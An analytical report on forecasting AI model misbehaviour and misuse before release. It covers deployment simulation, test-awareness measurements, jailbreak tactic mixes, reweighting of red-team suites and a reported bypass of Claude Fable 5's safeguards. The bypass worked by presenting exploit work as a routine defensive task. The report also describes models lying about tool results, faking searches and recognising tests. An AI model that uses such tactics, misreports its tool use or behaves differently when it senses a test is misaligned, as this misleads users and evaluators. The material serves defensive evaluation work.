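GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded only the last reply in each conversation. The comparison therefore tests whether the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses the same things before and after release, the forecast can look accurate even when both rates are wrong.

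The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned the model's honesty and conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned. All were rare, with the most common appearing in about 3 of every 1,000 replies.

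The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. A jailbreak suite made up of attacks that worked in the past has much the same design. The other was to assume that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

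Deployment Simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Challenging Prompts.

Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, pooled over three releases, so the two methods differ by only five cases, three of which concern extremism. Challenging Prompts drew no extremist replies from any of the models, so it couldn't detect the changes in the real rate, which went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. This is decent evidence that a random sample of traffic picks up changes that a collection of past failures misses, but the size of the advantage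 is very uncertain.

Predicting the exact rates was harder. The table gives some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
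| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were not significantly more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). They were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. These were 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and 3 of the other 9.

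A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't choose to trust the forecasts only in those categories, even if the simulation seems to work when it matters most. The 92 percent figure has the same problem.

The overall result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N,

where K is the number of misbehaving replies among N real ones. A lower score is better. Common categories affect the average far more than rare ones. Here, the simulation's large win on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking added another sizeable loss. In a forecast of misuse, everyday scams could swamp the rare dangerous goals in the same way, so a developer should score each goal separately.

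The researchers filed their first forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later they corrected errors in the figures for both simpler methods. In the comparison of exact rates with Challenging Prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the first forecasts, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. They publish all three values and say the last doesn't count as confirmation. Only the first forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model, and their advantage over Challenging Prompts could easily be due to chance.

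### Where the errors came from

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because these were the messages users had actually sent to GPT-5.4, any large gap from the real rate had to come from differences between the simulated environment and the product. The researchers compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the environment had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about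 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their system for generating replies differed from the product's, and they have since changed theirs.

This suggests that testing attacks on a bare model, without the product's classifiers and account bans, could distort the forecast more than a poor mix of tactics does. But the finding that users' messages mattered less may not apply to attacks, because ordinary users have little reason to change their requests when a new model arrives, while attackers change tactics as soon as the old ones stop working.

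Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the median category, they varied more during one model's time in production than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods. A forecast can therefore be wrong because of which weeks the developer measured.

OpenAI has kept using the method, but the accuracy of its forecasts has been hard to check so far. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of only 1.2-fold when GPT-5.5 regenerated its own conversations, but this tests the simulated environment rather than the forecast. OpenAI couldn't check its published forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

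OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, although the newer simulation found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of that drop presumably came from changes in the measurement or the traffic. To check a forecast later, a developer therefore has to keep the old grader and simulation working, even after building better ones.

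### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To see how recognisable the simulation was, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's conversations and label each as real traffic or a test. They also measured how often the model reasoned about oversight, such as how someone would grade or monitor its answer.

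| Source of GPT-5.2's conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests were easy to spot, mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions. But they covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating on tasks, and none was a jailbreak suite, so the results don't measure how recognisable synthetic attacks are. A developer could test this by asking the target model the same question about the developer's own collections of real and synthetic attempts. This amounts to a classifier two-sample test with the target model as the classifier.

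Newer models seem more likely to notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, in which another language model imitated the responses of software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the figure was 0.76 percent. A model may therefore recognize a test even when it is built from real conversations, at least when part of the environment is synthetic.

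### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 WildChat conversations whose users had agreed to publication. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies for these conversations, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those in production.

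Across the misalignment categories, which cover honesty and conduct, the forecasts were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, or 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning. About 95 percent of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. The main paper, which covers three of the models and all the categories, reports an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat result is surprisingly good given that those conversations were two to three years old.

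The forecasts were worse for six categories that mostly arise when a model acts as an agent, using tools or working through long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. The 37 can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6, because an error factor is never below 1 and most of the misalignment categories are among the six. A few very large errors probably account for much of the difference. Still, public chat logs are clearly a poor basis for forecasting what agents will do. This matters for misuse because many of the offenders in Anthropic's study of banned accounts were using a coding agent.

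The researchers also used WildChat to rank models from different companies. Fifteen models answered 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or helping with misuse. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

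Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Replies to ordinary prompts may indicate how safe a model is in general, including how likely it is to misbehave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failings, such as complying too readily or making things up, which ordinary prompts would also reveal.

The second explanation seems more likely. Few of the WildChat conversations could have tested a model's behaviour in a high-stakes situation, because about two-thirds had no more than two user messages and 3 percent were just a greeting. Both sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, which would produce some agreement by itself. And the researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

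An entirely synthetic test ranked the models in nearly the same order as real prompts did. This is encouraging for claims that one model is safer than another. It doesn't support using a synthetic test to forecast a failure rate, because two tests can rank models in the same order even if one produces ten times as many failures.

### Why the results don't carry over directly to misuse

Some of the 20 categories involve misuse, including help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing. But the simulation measures prohibited replies as a share of all replies, while a safety claim about misuse usually concerns the share of attempts that succeed. GPT-5.4 helped with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies. If 100 of the 100,000 messages were attempts to get such help, the success rate was 11.4 percent, but if 1,000 were, it was about 1.1 percent. The study doesn't count attempts,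 so the success rate can't be calculated from its results.

The ChatGPT forecasts also exclude many of the places where attackers work: the API, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, conversations with file attachments, Temporary Chats, and the accounts of users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. People trying to hide misuse have an obvious reason to use Temporary Chats or opt out of training.

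The most serious limitation for misuse is that past users can't react to the new model. Each simulated conversation ends after one new reply. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about misbehaviour in general rather than attackers who try again after a refusal.

Suppose each message succeeds 10 percent of the time against the old model and 5 percent against the new one, and each attacker keeps trying until they succeed or have failed ten times. Replaying the old messages would correctly show that success per message had halved. But if the tries are independent, the share of attackers who succeed would fall only from 65 to 40 percent, because attackers can retry after a refusal.

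Replaying a conversation that escalates gradually causes a different problem. The saved conversation includes the old model's replies to the early messages, but the new model might have refused one of those messages. If so, the replay tests the new model in a situation it would not have reached.

### A post-release check for misuse

A developer forecasting misuse should write down its predictions for each part of the attack as well as the total, so that it can identify the cause if the forecast is wrong.

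| Forecast before release | Measurement after release | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that use each tactic, for each goal | The same labels applied to a random sample of real attempts | The program uses the wrong mix, or attackers have changed tactics |
| Success rate of each tactic against the full product | The same judge applied to real attempts with that tactic | People carry out the tactic better or worse than the program does |
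| Chance of continuing after each refusal | Linked conversations from the same account | The program is too persistent or gives up too soon |
| Overall success rate per attempt | The same rate in the sample | One or more of the errors above, unless they cancel |

The developer should file these forecasts with an outside registry before release, along with the list of tactics, the judge's instructions, the measurement dates and the scoring rule. It should also file at least two rival forecasts. One is that the rates will stay the same as for the previous model. The other comes from replaying real attempts against the new model, which is Deployment Simulation restricted to attacks. If the synthetic suite's forecasts can't beat either rival, the suite adds no predictive value, though it may still find weaknesses.

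Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 7 to 21 days after release. Attackers need time to find and share new jailbreaks, so a misuse check needs a second measurement some months later. By then the developer will have fixed some of the reported weaknesses. The developer should record each change, or a fall in the success rate could make an overestimate look like an accurate forecast.

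The forecast error can be split into parts much as in Deployment Simulation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the suite succeeds 3.75 percent of the time against the bare model, while real attackers succeed 7 percent of the time. Running the suite against the full product gives 3 percent, so the missing safeguards had raised the forecast by 0.75 points. Using the same attacks in the real mix of tactics then gives 5 percent, so the wrong mix had lowered the forecast by 2 points. The remaining 2 points come from other causes, such as more persuasive wording or greater persistence by real attackers, or errors by the judge.

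About 2,250 independent attempts are enough to estimate a success rate of around 6 percent to within 1 percentage point, but it is difficult to get a sample that includes the attempts nobody detected.

### Counting attempts that nobody detected

Social media companies have a similar problem with posts that break their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's solution. Existing classifiers give each post a risk score, and the system samples high-scoring posts more often while giving every post some chance of selection. It then weights each sampled post by the inverse of that chance, which removes the bias towards high-scoring posts.

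A developer could do the same with conversations. In this invented example, reviewers read 2,000 conversations from each of two groups.

| Risk score | Conversations | Attempts found in 2,000 | Each one represents | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 400 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Low | 9,900,000 | 2 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

A simple random sample of 4,000 conversations would contain only about 12 attempts, so the weighting helps a lot. But a third of the estimated total depends on two low-risk conversations, and the low-risk group could plausibly contain anywhere from about 1,200 to 36,000 attempts. Two conversations are also too few to show much about which tactics appear in that group. If reviewers read 20,000 low-risk conversations and found 20 attempts, the range would narrow to roughly 6,000 to 15,000.

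False alarms can outnumber the real attempts in the low-risk group, so people should check every attempt that a model flags there. For tasks split across sessions, the developer should sample accounts instead of single conversations.

Undetected attempts can greatly change the overall success rate. Suppose the 20,000 high-risk attempts succeed 4 percent of the time and the 9,900 low-risk ones succeed 20 percent of the time, which is plausible because a safeguard can't block what it doesn't detect. The overall success rate is then 9.3 percent, but a developer that forecast 4 percent and checked only the attempts its classifiers had flagged would conclude that its forecast was exactly right.

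A second check is the two-detector estimate described earlier for chat logs, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls capture-recapture. It works better with classifiers and outside investigators' tips than with two similar classifiers, which are more likely to miss the same offenders.

User reports are less helpful for studying chatbot misuse than social media misuse, because usually nobody else is in the conversation to report it. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (2022) estimates how many offenders go unreported on Snapchat, using reports from users, who can report the people who target them.

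The developer can also measure detection directly by having human testers attack the product from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches 30 of 50 testers, it might be catching about 60 percent of real attackers. This estimate assumes the testers are as hard to catch as real attackers, so the developer would need evidence that the two groups behave alike.

None of these methods will produce a useful success rate for the rarest goals. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and attempts at catastrophic misuse could be much rarer than that. For those goals, a developer can investigate every confirmed attempt after release and check whether the developer's test covered the tactic used. Several months without a known success would be weak evidence that no attacker could succeed, as with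 an unclaimed bounty.

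## Correcting a mismatch and keeping the test current

A developer whose synthetic attacks differ from real ones can correct the mismatch without starting again. If the suite has the right tactics in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct the forecast by reweighting the results. If some tactics are missing, the developer needs to add attacks that use them. Either correction will become outdated because attackers keep changing what they do.

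### Reweighting

Reweighting means counting some synthetic attempts more heavily than others, so that each tactic makes up the same share of the weighted total as it does of real attempts. Each attempt's weight is its tactic's share of real attempts divided by that tactic's share of synthetic attempts. The table applies this to 1,000 synthetic attempts, using the invented figures from the opening section.

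| Tactic (invented figures) | Synthetic attempts | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 200 | 8 | 2.00 | 16.0 |
| Professional pretext | 50 | 5 | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| Gradual escalation | 150 | 18 | 1.00 | 18.0 |
| Encoding | 550 | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Plain request | 50 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 37.5 | | **62.5** |

The weighted successes total 62.5 out of 1,000, or 6.25 percent, which is the real rate. Multiplying each tactic's success rate by its real share and adding the results gives the same answer.

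Survey researchers call this post-stratification. A guide to Meta's software for correcting unrepresentative surveys, *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), warns that a group with very few respondents can get very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. Here, 50 pretexts represent 250. Each pretext that works adds half a percentage point to the forecast, so if three had worked instead of five, the forecast would have been 5.25 percent.

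The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² ÷ Σw²,

where w is the weight of each attempt and the sums cover all attempts. For the table it is 377, so 1,000 badly distributed attempts carry about as much information as 377 in the real proportions. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) cautions that effective sample size can't fully describe the accuracy of any particular estimate. In this case pretexts have both the largest weight and a high success rate, so the true figure is nearer 350. The forecast has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 attempts in the real mix.

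Near-copies reduce the information further. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If the program wrote its 1,000 attacks from 100 templates and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. As a rough approximation, combining the two corrections leaves the equivalent of about 200 attempts.

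The improvement that takes the least work is to run more of the attacks with large weights. About two-thirds of the forecast's variance comes from the 50 pretexts, and adding 200 more would cut the margin of error from 2.5 points to 1.7. For a new suite, the most efficient plan makes the number of attempts for each tactic proportional to p√[s(1 − s)], where p is the tactic's real share and s is its expected success rate. With these figures, the suite would have about 330 pretexts, and about 20 encoding attacks instead of 550.

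A developer may know how often real misuse attempts use each tactic and how often they pursue each goal, but not how often each tactic is used for each goal. It can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the tactic shares, then the goal shares, and repeats until both fit. Matching both sets of shares doesn't guarantee that the combinations are right. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) uses similar weights to make tests of map-prediction models reflect the places where people will use them.

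### Checking that a tactic works equally well in both sets

Reweighting assumes that synthetic and real attempts with the same tactic succeed equally often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives good reason to doubt this. In that study, a language model rewrote each harmful query 25 times, and some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, though the underlying query was the same. Synthetic and real pretexts could still have similar average success rates, but a developer has to check whether they do.

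One check is to send a small sample of real, single-message attempts to the new model. In the example, the reweighted suite predicts 25 successes among 400 real attempts. Allowing for chance in both sets, any count from about 11 to 39 would be consistent with that prediction, so the check would detect only a large error. It would also miss errors that cancel out, such as real pretexts working better than synthetic ones while real role-play works worse.

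It's better to use most of the real sample on the tactics that contribute most to the forecast, such as pretexts, which contribute 2.5 of the 6.25 points. If real pretexts work better or worse than synthetic ones, the developer can use the real figure in the forecast.

The 400 real attempts alone would also give a forecast, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, slightly smaller than the reweighted suite's margin with 1,000 attempts. A developer with several hundred suitable real attempts should therefore base its forecast mainly on those. It can use synthetic attempts for cases that real ones don't cover well, such as rare goals and long conversations that make no sense when replayed.

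### Bounds for missing tactics

Weighting can't make up for a tactic that is missing from the suite, because there are no attempts to weight. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey that is meant to describe North America but only questions people in the United States. No weighting of the answers will show what Canadians think.

The developer can still work out how much the gap could matter. Suppose 10 percent of real attempts use tactics missing from the test, and the other 90 percent succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Those 90 percent contribute 5.6 points to the overall success rate. The missing tactics contribute nothing if they never work and 10 points if they always do, so the overall rate is between 5.6 and 15.6 percent. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) uses the same reasoning in medical statistics, where some kinds of patient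 never receive one of the treatments under study. It estimates the effect where there are data and assumes the best and worst cases elsewhere. The range widens in proportion to the share of patients without data.

Many researchers would rather report one number than a range that wide. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) calls unjustified precision "incredible certitude". One form is "wishful extrapolation", which would include reporting a 6.25 percent success rate for all attempts because the tested ones succeeded at that rate.

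The developer can narrow the range by making stronger assumptions, as long as it states them. If the missing tactics work no better than the best tactic in the suite, which succeeds 12 percent of the time, the upper limit falls from 15.6 to 6.8 percent. That assumption is hard to defend. A tactic may be missing from the suite because it is new, in which case the developer won't have trained the model to resist it.

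*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which forecast how often a model would leak passwords, shows how badly the known attacks can mislead. The mildest family of attack prompts never had more than a 0.7 percent chance of working on any password. Prompts from an optimisation program had a better than even chance on 25 of the 40 passwords. Anyone who had tested only the mild family and assumed the rest were similar would have underestimated the chance of a leak on those 25 passwords by a factor of at least 70.

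### Writing attacks for the gaps

Even a few attacks that use the missing tactics can narrow the range a lot. If the developer runs 30 of them, mixing the tactics in the same proportions as real attackers do, and none works, it can be 95 percent confident that such attacks succeed less than about 10 percent of the time. The overall range then shrinks from 5.6–15.6 percent to 5.6–6.6 percent. This again assumes that the new attacks work about as well as real ones.

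Before new attacks are written, the developer should set aside part of its reference set. The program, or the people writing the attacks, can study the rest. If the developer measured the new suite against examples the program had learned from, a suite that merely copied them would get an excellent score. All attempts from one account should go on the same side of the split, and so should all copies of one template. Holding back the most recent attempts also helps, because the suite has to match future attacks.

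A language model can write new attacks from a description of the tactic and a few real examples. The developer can also get varied wording by recombining tactics mined from chat logs, but still has to set realistic proportions. Some gaps can't be closed with new wording and need a new kind of test, such as a program that can split a task across several sessions.

The developer then labels the new attacks without relying on the instructions that produced them, because a program told to write a professional pretext may just attach a job title to a plain request. The developer compares the labeled attacks with the held-back real attempts, and can stop adjusting the suite once the two sets differ no more than two samples of real attempts would differ from each other.

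Each time the developer looks at the held-back attempts and adjusts the suite, those attempts become less useful as an independent check. After a few rounds, the developer needs fresh ones. Outside researchers will struggle to get them because, as Kaur notes, no large public collection of real adversarial traffic seems to exist.

Nobody can write attacks for tactics that haven't appeared yet. If the Good-Turing estimate is that such tactics will make up 4 percent of future attempts, the range will stay at least 4 points wide.

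### How quickly jailbreaks changed in 2023

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They needed jailbreaks with dates, but AI companies don't release their traffic, so they partly reconstructed a timeline for February to December 2023.

Most of the data came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site, which showed how the votes for 76 templates changed over time. They then simulated two kinds of user. Novices picked templates in proportion to each template's net votes, so one with 300 votes was three times as likely to be chosen as one with 100. Experienced users picked templates in proportion to how fast each template's votes were rising. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates, and each draw was equally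 likely to simulate a novice or an experienced user.

This produced about 3,000 jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues took about 900 more from the prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected. They discarded most of that collection, largely because those prompts served only one purpose. They gave nearly every template a different harmful request and added 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. When set to flag 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, it caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period if it was retrained every week, compared with 95.8 percent without retraining. Retraining worked equally well whether people labelled the new data or the detector used its own predictions as labels.

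That last result depended on good initial training. The next table shows the results when the researchers started with only one week of labelled data and allowed false alarms on 0.3 percent of harmless prompts. Without retraining, the detector caught 95.5 percent of jailbreaks.

| Who labelled the new data | Retrained weekly | Retrained monthly | Retrained every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
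| The detector itself | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

How often the detector was retrained hardly mattered with human labels, and retraining it every two months on its own labels did not improve it. A developer that updates its attack suite automatically could have the same problem if its labeller keeps assigning new tactics to old categories.

The results probably understate how fast a matched suite would age. Each of the 76 templates appears about 40 times on average, so a retrained detector has often seen the same template before. Net votes also accumulate, so the simulated novices keep choosing old favourites even if real users had abandoned them. The timeline also contains only single-message, general-purpose jailbreaks, and the retrained detector did badly on attacks unlike those in the data, catching 14 percent of the successful attacks from one optimisation program and 10 percent from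 another.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that detects attacks by their effects instead of by familiar wording. When a model gives a harmful reply, the monitor removes the harmful request from the user's prompt, inserts ten others in turn, and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 79 and 51 percent of the same two groups of attacks. It is a promising way to find tactics that the suite lacks, although it can't detect a trick that works for only one request.

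### How safeguards change the attacks

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it, but attackers facing a released product will. Malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, according to earlier work cited in *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection. Chatbot users can test a safeguard just as easily, because they can see which requests the chatbot refuses.

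A new safeguard therefore changes the mix of tactics that the developer used to test it. In the five-tactic example, if the developer blocks gradual escalation completely, the success rate forecast from the old mix falls from 6.25 to 4.45 percent. But if everyone who used escalation switches to professional pretexts, the rate will be 5.95 percent, and most of the improvement disappears. If they all leave for a competitor's model instead, 5.2 percent of the remaining attempts will succeed, even though the number of successes will have dropped by 29 percent.

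Real attempts collected before release show how people attacked the old safeguards, so even a perfectly matched suite starts to become outdated as soon as the new ones go live. The developer can allow for this by publishing a range. In the example, the range would run from 4.45 percent, if the blocked attackers keep trying what no longer works, to 5.95 percent, if they all move to the best remaining tactic. The developer could also ask human testers to attack the new safeguards for a few days and record which tactics they switch to, although skilled testers may adapt faster than ordinary users.

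### Fixed dates or measured drift

A developer can refresh its suite on fixed dates or only when measurements show that attacks have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared similar options for programs that sort Android malware into families. A small neural network was 82 percent accurate without retraining and 97 percent accurate when retrained on every batch of 50 samples. Retraining it only when a drift detector raised an alarm gave 95 percent accuracy with about 65 percent fewer retrainings.

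This is a good result for triggered updates, but it is somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data and chose the detector's settings after seeing how each performed. They also didn't test a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings, such as retraining on every third batch, which might have done nearly as well. The savings would be smaller for an attack suite, because measuring drift in tactics requires collecting and labelling new real attempts, which is much of the work of a refresh.

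The choice of measurement also matters, because an overall score can hide a growing mismatch. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector's overall accuracy score stayed almost perfect for months while malware from families it had never seen grew from 1.3 to 18 percent of the monthly total. The detector caught only 70 to 96 percent of this new malware, compared with 97 to 99 percent of malware from known families. For attacks on AI models, the equivalent warning sign is growth in the "other" category of tactics, which could begin well before the overall success rate changes.

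When only the shares of known tactics change, the developer can reweight the existing results without running new attacks. A new tactic requires new attacks, so an alarm should distinguish between the two cases. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm meant to do this. For each known source of attacks, it measures how unusual the last ten prompts would be if they came from that source. It goes off only if even the best-fitting source explains the prompts poorly three times in a row. A switch from one known source to another should therefore set it off only briefly, if at all, and after 12 new prompts the old source no longer affects the result.

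The alarm detected 46 percent of unseen sources. A version that uses the whole history detected 65 percent, but it can keep reacting to old evidence. Qian and colleagues also assume that prompts come from one source at a time. A window that mixes two known sources may match neither, which could cause a false alarm. Ordinary product traffic mixes thousands of attackers, so the method seems better suited to watching a single account.

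For the product as a whole, a developer could label 200 randomly chosen real attempts each month. A tactic that makes up 2 percent of attempts would appear in that sample at least once about 98 percent of the time. In the five-tactic example, chance alone could move the reweighted success rate by about half a percentage point in either direction, so a trigger set lower than that would often go off when nothing had changed.

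A serious weakness of measuring drift is that it misses new tactics that get past the classifiers used to find attempts, because the measured mix won't change. Refreshing the test on fixed dates can help, provided that each refresh includes a search of unflagged conversations and outside reports. A sensible policy would be to refresh after a drift alarm, after any major change to the model or its safeguards, and at least every few months regardless.

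Whenever the suite changes, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same model. Otherwise, if the success rate rises from 4 to 6 percent, nobody will know whether the model got worse or the attacks got better.

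## What a mismatch does to a safety claim

A poor match between test attacks and real ones can invalidate one safety claim but not another, even when both rest on the same experiments. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example. Anthropic published detailed test results, and within days outside researchers reported a way past the safeguards. The US government's reaction then forced the company to spell out what it had claimed.

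### What Anthropic tested before release

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because it is extremely good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 adds classifiers that block dangerous requests. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

In the launch announcement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as safe for general use. It said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale. In the model's system card, a report on its testing, Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The table shows the main evidence for cybersecurity.

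| Test | What people or programs attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, up to 400 turns per run | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successes |
| 30 publicly known jailbreaks, one message each | Fable 5 | No harmful replies |
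| UK AI Security Institute, a few days | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A jailbreak for single messages within hours; partial success on longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One strategy that exploited a vulnerability in Firefox |

The automated attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic trained to help with any request. It could rewind the conversation after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failure on Fable 5 most likely meant the safeguards had worked. Because the same attacker faced each model, the gap between 5 and 57 percent is good evidence that Fable 5 is harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, at least for this attacker.

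The 5 percent figure is much weaker evidence of how often real attackers would succeed. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the tasks mostly simple and "not representative of real cyber usage". Some involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server. Harder tasks would probably have lowered the figure, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on harder tasks.

Another problem could have made the figure too low. Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and it built this attacker as part of the same effort. The classifiers may therefore have learned to recognise patterns in this attacker's attempts. If so, they would do worse against people who attack differently.

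When Fable 5 blocks a request, it falls back to Opus 4.8, which may still do the work. The same attacker completed 57 percent of tasks on Opus 4.8. The 5 percent figure therefore measures access to the stronger model, which is what Anthropic most wanted to restrict, rather than how often a user of the product would get the prohibited result.

The two smallest tests in the table are among the most informative. None of the 30 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, but the UK government's testers, who could invent their own, found a working single-message jailbreak within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The testers warned against using the time they took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test. Still, a developer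 that had run only the 30 known jailbreaks would have gotten a false impression of the safeguards from the model's perfect score.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

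Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, gives the fullest outside account of the Amazon research in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her the paper. She writes that the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused an openly security-related request about the code but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as a routine defensive task. They then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

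Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

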